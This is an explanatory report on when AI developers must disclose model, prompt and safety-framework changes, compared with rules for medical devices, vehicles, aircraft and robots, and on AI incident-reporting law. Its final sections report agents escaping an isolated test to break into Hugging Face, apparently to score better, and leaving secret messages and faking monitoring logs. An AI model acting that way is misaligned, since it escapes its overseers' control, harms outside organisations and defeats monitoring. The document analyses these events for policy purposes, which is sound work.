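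Whether a developer must disclose a change to the system prompt depends largely on what counts as the model. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that works out from its input how to produce outputs, which might be broad enough to include the prompt. But it identifies frontier models by the computation used in training, and editing a prompt involves no training. A developer could reasonably conclude that the same model with new instructions is not a modified version. On that reading, xAI would not have had to send California a report on the May 2025 edit to Grok's prompt. The AI Office would receive the new prompt in the next Model Report, up to six months later.

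Whether a developer must disclose a hidden filter depends on when the developer adds it and what it is for. Anthropic's limit on Claude Fable 5 came with a new model in June 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Assuming that Fable 5 exceeded the computation threshold, Anthropic had to publish a transparency report. The report had to mention the limit if it was a general restriction on use or a step taken under the company's framework. Otherwise, the paragraph that led to the protests was voluntary. If Anthropic had added the same limit a month later, it could have argued that it had changed a filter and not the model.

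A developer that secretly loosened a filter would face more legal risk. If its framework promised to filter requests for help with biological weapons, removing the filter could breach the framework, and denying the removal could break the ban on false statements. The developer could change the framework first, but would then have to publish and justify the new version within 30 days. In the EU, loosening the filter could also undermine the developer's case that the risks are acceptable. The developer would then need a new Model Report before the change took effect.

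None of these AI rules requires a developer to tell a user that a filter has just weakened an answer. European consumers may have a better claim under an older law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019. If a company changes a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as agreed, Article 19 requires it to inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service worse in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can usually cancel without charge. Whether a limit like the one on Fable 5 counts as minor could depend on how much of a subscriber's work it affected. The directive covers only consumers, so it would not protect a company that used the chatbot for its business.

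## What happens when a company rewrites its own safety rules?

Editing a safety framework can be a safety-relevant modification even if no product changes, because the framework determines which tests the company must run on a new model, which results count as dangerous, and which safeguards the company must then add.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking skill. A new model scores 40, but 55 after the company fine-tunes it (trains it further) on hacking. If the framework requires a test of the fine-tuned version, the company must add the safeguards. If the company deletes that requirement, it can release the same model without the safeguards, and users will have no way to tell.

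### OpenAI and the fine-tuning tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the company to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, so that it would see the worst known case. OpenAI reasoned that fine-tuning might bring out abilities that ordinary testing would miss.

The company replaced that document on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its o3 model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers still measure how much an attacker could get from a model, using a version that rarely refuses and the best available tools. But the framework now mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI no longer promises to run fine-tuning tests on models that it keeps on its own servers, though it may still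 do so.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). He added that he was happy overall to see the company update the framework, which it was not strictly required to do.

It is fair to say that OpenAI made this edit "quietly", but it announced the new framework and attached a list of twelve key changes. The list includes some that critics disliked, such as the removal of persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, but it doesn't mention dropping the fine-tuning tests. The nearest item describes the new passage on testing as "more detail". The list also doesn't mention that OpenAI ended its promise to run evaluations whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled, or that it now seeks outside testing only when it thinks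 a release warrants it. The old framework called for outside auditors to check evaluations on a schedule set by an internal advisory group. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the list as a changelog.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasons for the update. OpenAI could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. That might explain why it would drop a slow procedure, but the post does not mention fine-tuning. The framework itself suggests a better reason, that tests should match the access an attacker will have. Outsiders can't fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI keeps, unless they steal the weights or OpenAI offers fine-tuning as a service. The framework lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can require a new assessment.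 This position is defensible, but readers have to infer it.

The new framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the change, and it must keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the provision showed none of OpenAI's safety promises were "carved in stone". Mowshowitz liked the public acknowledgement and wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival too.

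### Anthropic's edit before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts protections into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, is for models that pose dangers such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, Anthropic narrowed this requirement so that it no longer covered theft by employees who had access to "systems that process model weights".

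Anthropic described the change as minor, arguing that stolen weights account for little of the risk from amateurs seeking weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant, and he guessed that the exemption could cover a large share of its technical staff. Criminal groups often break into a company through an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own staff from stealing a model may not be able to stop outsiders either. Other thieves might want the model for its commercial value, and once stolen it could spread to people who would misuse it.

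The timing also worried Greenblatt. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If the company's security met the new standard but not the old one, it might have been breaking its own policy until it edited the rules. Greenblatt accepted that there could be an innocent explanation, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up. The discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a statement in which Anthropic called the ASL-3 protections "precautionary and provisional" because it had not determined whether Opus 4 definitively needed them. That statement wouldn't settle Greenblatt's question, because the policy required ASL-3 security even when the need was uncertain.

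One reader replied that a late change can be reasonable, because a company understands a risk better as the risk gets closer and may honestly conclude that its original rule was too strict. The reader conceded that outsiders would struggle to tell this from a biased judgement. Greenblatt answered that people need time to comment on a policy before the company applies it, so weakening one at the last minute should count against a company unless it has a good explanation. The reader came to favour a short public comment period before each change, which would be little trouble for a company that planned ahead.

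They could have this argument because Anthropic kept a public page showing each edit to the policy and the reason for it. Greenblatt thanked the company for the page. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, all of which expect to update them. In the provisions that METR quotes, only Anthropic promises to publish changes before they take effect and to log every difference. Microsoft promises to publish them as they take effect "where appropriate", and xAI says only that it intends to publish updates. To find all the edits OpenAI made in April 2025, readers had to compare two documents of more than 20 pages each.

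### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic openly made a much larger change. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it could not provide adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

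Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. Under the old rule, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown, which put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the dangerous ability. He didn't believe this had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. His argument is plausible, because people tend to look less hard for a result that would hurt them. But it also supports having someone independent run the tests, which would relieve the pressure without removing the pledge.

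Critics objected, but Anthropic did not restore the pledge. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the new policy as favoring voluntary restraint over hard commitments. It added that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no robust commitment against releasing highly dangerous models either. California's law did not prevent the change, because Anthropic complies with it through a separate framework. Gallagher criticizes that framework for defining risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them.

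Disclosure alone therefore did not restrain Anthropic here, but four months later public protest made it reveal the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 within about a day. That limit affected paying customers, who could leave, and Anthropic could make it visible by accepting a few more false alarms. The pledge to pause, by contrast, protected the public, most of whom are not customers, and keeping it might have made the company lose its place among the leading developers. Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that publicity works best when the people who object have something the company needs.

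### Watchtower and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, which published Gallagher's article, records changes to the major AI companies' safety policies on a public dashboard called Watchtower. It also records apparent violations and publishes an analysis of each case. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its entries are best read as one side of the argument and checked against the companies' own documents.

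Several of its findings concern companies that kept a rule's wording but interpreted it narrowly. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI justified the release by saying the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro the following week. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini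 3.1 Pro, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

The most serious complaint concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. When OpenAI uses such a model internally on a large scale, its framework requires safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model itself acts harmfully. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI may have broken its own framework and therefore SB 53.

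OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that its tests indicated GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

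The wording supports the complaint. The framework's table lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risks column, and the required safeguards carry no such condition. Adler, Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, also concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

OpenAI has a better argument elsewhere in the document, which lets it show that a model is safe from misalignment by showing that the model can't act autonomously. If its tests were good enough, they might therefore have satisfied the framework even on the Midas Project's reading. But OpenAI acknowledges that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work.

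California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding appears to have become public since. Whether or not OpenAI broke the law, it announced a narrower reading of its rule in the system card for the model that the rule would have constrained. If it had amended the framework instead, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

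### Rewriting the rules after an incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By late August OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in response, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI also called for a stronger version of SB 53, the California AI law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert suggested to Fortune (2026) that a stricter law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Announcing a rewrite in advance gives critics some warning, but they need a draft to tell which safeguards would get stronger or weaker.

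### What a useful change notice contains

A reader needs four things from a notice: the exact difference between the old and new rules, the reason for it, the date it takes effect, and the models it affects. For OpenAI's edit on fine-tuning, an invented notice could be as short as this:

- **Difference:** We no longer promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. We will fine-tune where the expected access calls for it, for example if we release the weights.
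- **Reason:** Outsiders cannot fine-tune a model whose weights we keep, unless we let them.
- **Effective date:** 15 April 2025.
- **Models affected:** o3 and later models. We did not test o3 under the old rule.

The reason and the last sentence are both made up, but a statement like the last sentence would have answered Greenblatt's question about Claude Opus 4. A company that lowers a standard just before releasing a model should disclose whether the model met the old standard.

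The EU's Code of Practice comes close to requiring such a notice. According to METR, a signatory's changelog must give a version number, a date and the reasons for each update. California's rule lets a company publish its new framework without marking what it removed. Neither explicitly requires the company to name the affected models.

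## What must makers of robots, vehicles and medical devices disclose?

AI developers can usually decide for themselves whether a change to a model is big enough to disclose. Makers of physical products have less freedom because regulators set more of the criteria, and some changes need approval before release.

### Approval before the change

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that its device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Under the regulation that Hendrix and Daley (2017) discuss, the maker must submit a new 510(k) if it later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. It must do so at least 90 days before it starts selling the changed device.

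The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test into questions about software. RAPS's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on 510(k) Device Modifications* covers the earlier draft. According to that article, a maker will probably need a new 510(k) if the change could create or alter a hazardous situation, require a new way to control a risk, or affect how the device works clinically. A maker usually doesn't need one for a change that only fixes security, or for a repair that returns the device to the specification the FDA last cleared.

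The maker answers these questions itself. If it decides that a change is minor, it only has to document the decision internally (Dunning, *FDA Updating Guidance on 510(k) Submissions for Product Software Changes*). The FDA may not see that document unless an inspector asks for it.

Waiting for clearance is especially inconvenient for a company that wants to retrain an algorithm several times a year. In December 2022, Congress expressly authorized the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, which describe a range of later changes in advance. The maker includes the plan in its marketing application and can then make those changes without a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications,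 the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, and its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals. The company tests each new version on the same 400 scans, all of which show a bleed. Fifty come from a portable scanner.

| Scans | Bleeds found by the old version | Bleeds found by the retrained version |
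|---|---|---|
| 350 from fixed scanners | 322 (92%) | 335 (96%) |
| 50 from the portable scanner | 46 (92%) | 41 (82%) |
| All 400 | 368 (92%) | 376 (94%) |

Say the plan requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds found to be at least 88%. If the software finds a share p of n bleeds, the lower end is roughly

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This comes to 91.7% for the retrained version, so that version passes. But it misses nine bleeds on the portable scanner, compared with four for the old version. If the plan also forbids a drop of more than three percentage points on any type of scanner, the new version fails and the company should not release it. A real plan would also limit false alarms.

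The FDA does not review each retraining, so it has to spot the weakness when it reviews the plan. Hospitals learn of the changes through the product's labelling, which the agency's guidance asks makers to keep up to date. If the company wanted the software to read MRI scans as well, it would have to go back to the FDA, unless the plan already allowed this. The August 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

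If a maker tries to reduce a risk to health by correcting or removing a device that is already in use, it must separately report this to the FDA within ten working days of starting. Intuitive Surgical failed to make such a report about its surgical instruments. A software repair can count as a correction, but an ordinary improvement does not. A maker that decides not to report a correction must keep a record of its reasons.

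### Update control for vehicles

UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates for vehicles, entered into force in January 2021. The EU has applied it to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. It builds on type approval, in which a government authority approves a model before the maker can sell it. The maker must run an approved process for managing updates, whether it sends them over the air or installs them in a workshop, as itemis' *UNECE R156* explains.

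The maker must check whether each update affects anything the authority approved, such as the steering. If it does, the maker may need an extended or new approval before releasing the update. The maker also gives the approved software an identification number. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains that this number can be read from the car. An inspector can use it to check whether the car has the approved software.

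Under this regulation, drivers get better notice of updates than most chatbot users do. Before an over-the-air update, the maker must tell the driver its purpose, any changes to the car's functions, how long it will take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the maker must tell the driver whether the update succeeded and what changed. But the authority does not have to approve updates that don't affect the type approval, and the regulation does not require a public log.

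Type approval mainly governs new vehicles, while national registration laws govern cars already on the road. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, listed this as an open problem and called for countries to harmonise their laws.

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve the vehicles or their updates. A carmaker that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and must normally write to owners within 60 days. These duties also apply when the remedy is an over-the-air update. If the carmaker doesn't believe there is a defect, it can change the software without filing a recall, as Tesla did with its 2021 update for detecting emergency lights.

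A less well-known rule partly fills this gap by requiring carmakers to send NHTSA copies of any message about a defect that they send to more than one dealer or owner, even if they consider the defect unrelated to safety. The rule could cover a release note that describes an update as fixing a malfunction, but probably not one that mentions only "improvements", so carmakers have a reason to keep their release notes vague.

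China has gone further with a February 2025 notice from its industry ministry and market regulator, which requires carmakers to file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them. Updates that alter a car's approved technical parameters need approval. The notice forbids carmakers to use an update to hide a defect or avoid responsibility, and if an update serves as a recall, the carmaker must file a recall plan with the market regulator. A mandatory national standard on software updates has also applied to new types of car since 1 January 2026. Under these rules, Tesla would have had to file its 2021 update whether or not it admitted a defect. However, the public does not necessarily see what carmakers file with the ministry.

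Crash reports can also reveal a bad update. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The version that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones. Companies had to name the software version in each report but could ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. When NHTSA agreed, outsiders could count the crashes but not tell whether they had become more common after a particular update.

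UN negotiators have since written a separate regulation for automated driving systems. It relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, and on the maker's reports on how the system performs on the road.

### Duties of candour

A maker can meet a filing deadline and still mislead the regulator. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) makes this a crime for the companies responsible for self-driving vehicles and for those licensed to operate them without a driver. Section 24 creates three offences:

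- giving the government false or misleading information that is relevant to safety
- failing to provide such information when a rule or an official notice requires it
- destroying, suppressing or altering it in order to keep accurate information from the government

Information is relevant if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This standard is stricter than California's rule on modified AI models because the company's opinion of what matters is not decisive. Cruise's written report to NHTSA, which left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, would probably have been misleading under this test.

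The maximum sentence is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Prosecutors don't have to prove that disclosure would have prevented the incident, but the accused can escape the more serious charge by proving that the earlier offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

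If a company commits an offence under section 24, some of its staff can go to prison. The government may require each company to nominate a person responsible for the information it provides. That person is also guilty of the company's offence, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. These rules would make it risky for an executive to sign a report without checking whether the engineers left anything out.

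The act leaves some large gaps. It creates no general duty to volunteer safety-relevant information, so a company that withholds it commits no offence unless a rule or notice requires it. Companies owe their disclosure duties to the government, not to passengers or pedestrians. The offences also don't apply to driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

The UK regime under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not yet fully in operation. CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). The act's provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). Some passenger services may therefore start before the candour offences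 apply to anyone.

#### The US aviation law of 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its disclosure rules, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, apply to airliners and other large aircraft. The manufacturer must give the FAA details of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. It must also disclose failures that it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic, and any handling that meets the standard only with the help of software.

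These categories closely fit MCAS, the MAX's flight-control software. Boeing would probably now have to report its test pilot's "catastrophic" simulator result. It would also have to report the expansion of MCAS to low speeds, because a manufacturer must disclose any new information or design change that would materially alter its earlier submissions.

The act also requires the FAA to ensure that flight manuals describe any system that can act without the crew's command and explain what to do if it fails. This may be the act's most useful protection for pilots. However, the act requires disclosure only to the FAA as a whole, so information could still fail to reach the officials who need it, as happened with MCAS.

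A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what Boeing expected simulator training to cost. In setting the penalty, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. The disclosure rules exclude supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing aircraft design and often belong to companies other than the original manufacturer.

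The FAA proposed the detailed regulations in January 2024 but had not finalized them by September 2025, when it published a broader rule, *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025). Since 3 November 2025, that rule has prohibited people from knowingly omitting a material fact from many kinds of aviation record. Few FAA regulations had previously prohibited this, according to the pilots' association AOPA.

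The FAA had first proposed to prohibit unintentional omissions too. Airlines, pilots and parts suppliers objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems voluntarily, and the agency dropped that part of the proposal. It can still withdraw an approval connected with an innocent error, but the error itself is no longer a violation.

### Substantial modification of robots

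The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers most industrial robots. It does not require a maker to announce every update. Its main rule concerns a substantial modification, which is a physical or digital change to a machine already on the market or in use that meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
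- It makes further protection necessary, either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties, including carrying out a new conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the legal requirements), as Taylor Wessing's *New rules for machinery products* (2023) explains. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt, according to Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery, the novelties of EU Regulation*.

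The earlier example of the faster warehouse robots shows how much this definition leaves out. Suppose the warehouse company increased the robots' speed itself, against the manufacturer's instructions. The risk rises because the scanners now need to detect people from further away. If the company can reset the existing scanners to the longer distance, it may not need new protective devices, so the change may not be substantial. If the scanners' range is too short and the company has to connect new ones to the safety controls, it probably becomes a manufacturer. Leaving the scanners unchanged would be equally dangerous in both cases.

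If the robot's maker sends out the faster setting, it can argue that it planned the change. A regulator might reply that the exception covers only changes the maker had considered in its original risk assessment.

The regulation's rules on records may be more useful to investigators. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep this information easy to access at all times. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not. For five years after each upload of safety software, a log must show the version and any intervention. A national authority can obtain the log with a reasoned request, but the regulation gives no such right to a visitor injured by the robot.

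The regulation excludes many electrical household appliances, so it is uncertain which home robots these rules will cover. A robot vacuum cleaner probably counts as such an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and carries laundry is harder to classify.

#### How the AI Act treats high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" differently. For a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, it is a change that the provider did not plan in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. If the system continues to learn after release, the provider can avoid reassessment by describing the expected changes in advance, much as a device maker can with a change control plan in the United States.

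If an outside body certified the system, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. Many providers of standalone systems can assess their own systems, so they may only have to repeat that assessment and update their records.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to describe their updates as insignificant.

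The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems. Robot makers should not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, robots will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's software rules but not to the additional AI requirements.

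Medical devices did not receive the same treatment. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, complained in *AI omnibus* (2026) that their makers still face overlapping duties under the AI Act and medical device law. It estimated that removing this duplication would save a typical small machinery manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year.

### Robots in American homes and factories

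No US federal agency has to approve an ordinary home robot before it goes on sale, and no federal rule requires its maker to disclose each safety-relevant update. The main duty comes from the Consumer Product Safety Act, which requires a company to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it has information that reasonably supports concluding that its product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company must report within 24 hours, although it can normally take up to ten working days to investigate first.

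This duty depends on evidence of danger, so it can apply to a repair but often not to the change that made the repair necessary. Suppose a maker sends its household humanoids an update that strengthens their grip. If it has no evidence of a defect or an unreasonable risk, it doesn't have to tell the commission. If the new grip then breaks someone's wrist, the maker may have to report the danger. The public may not see the report for some time, because the commission generally can't publish it before taking formal action, agreeing a remedy or getting the company's consent.

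Makers of robots built only for factories have even fewer federal duties, because those robots are not consumer products. OSHA, the workplace-safety agency, mainly regulates employers. An employer must report a worker's death within eight hours, and an amputation or admission to hospital within 24. The robot's maker does not have to tell OSHA about the accident or about an update that preceded it. Unless the maker's contract with the employer requires notice of updates, the employer may have to investigate the accident without knowing that the robot had changed.

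## When must an AI safety incident be reported?

If an AI developer loses control of a model and someone dies, California normally gives the developer 15 days to report it, while OSHA gives an employer eight hours to report a worker's death. So far, the definition of a reportable incident has mattered more than the deadlines. During 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside organisations' computers, but none of these break-ins clearly met the definition in American state law, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

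### Critical safety incidents in three US states

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) materialises and causes harm.
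- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same list in their laws. Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss, because the other clauses require actual harm.

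An earlier version of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, amendments limited the provisions on model weights and loss of control to incidents that cause death or bodily injury. Without that limit, a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody got hurt.

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test, which leaves a developer less room to argue that its investigation isn't finished. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

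Suppose that in March 2027 an AI agent escapes from a test and disrupts a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. The hospital calls the developer on 1 March. By noon on 3 March, the developer can reasonably believe from its logs that its agent was responsible, and on 12 March its investigators confirm this. The developer must report to Illinois by noon on 6 March. California's deadline is 18 March if reasonable belief counts as discovery, or 27 March if only confirmation does. SB 53 doesn't specify which counts. If patients were still in danger, the 24-hour rule would apply first.

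A developer's report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. California's reporting form must also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The public can't obtain these reports under the states' public records laws. Each state will instead produce an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

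### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident". Article 3 defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
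- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition covers some harms that the American laws leave out. For example, recruitment software that unlawfully rejected women could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. But the definition still requires harm, so it leaves out near misses.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

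The provider must also investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. These duties will have little effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

Article 55 of the act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act sets no number of days, but the Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

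### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and was running the models in an isolated environment without internet access. A large group of agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test. Nobody had instructed them to attack another company. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

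Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and stopped it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it told the public the next day.

If SB 53 applied and the 15 days ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the attack to the state. But the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. If it should have recognised the danger then, its report was already overdue when Hugging Face caught the intruders.

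### Did California law require a report?

The attack caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had to report it only if the clause on deception applied. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) divide that clause into three conditions and find some doubt about each.

**Deception.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass their developer's test with stolen information, which could count as deceiving the developer. But they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use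 these logs to monitor agents, so this finding makes the condition much easier to meet.

The clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and apparently did not plan for an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore think the incident arguably falls outside this exclusion. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in describing the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

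**Increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena expect this to be the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack caused limited financial harm, and they consider it far from an event that kills dozens of people. They also point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities raise the potential consequences of its actions, so a greater ability to hack isn't enough to show that the condition is met.

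There is also a reasonable argument that SB 53 required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and both descriptions fit the incident fairly well. An incident can also demonstrate a risk without causing harm, as a near miss between two airliners does. But SB 53 doesn't specify how strongly an incident must indicate a risk of catastrophic harm.

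California's government decided that no report was necessary. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He testified about two weeks before METR reported the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". In the remarks Mission Local quotes, neither Snow nor the spokesperson said which condition the attack failed to meet.

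At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, complained that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Because reports are confidential, the public cannot easily tell whether a company had nothing to report or illegally failed to report.

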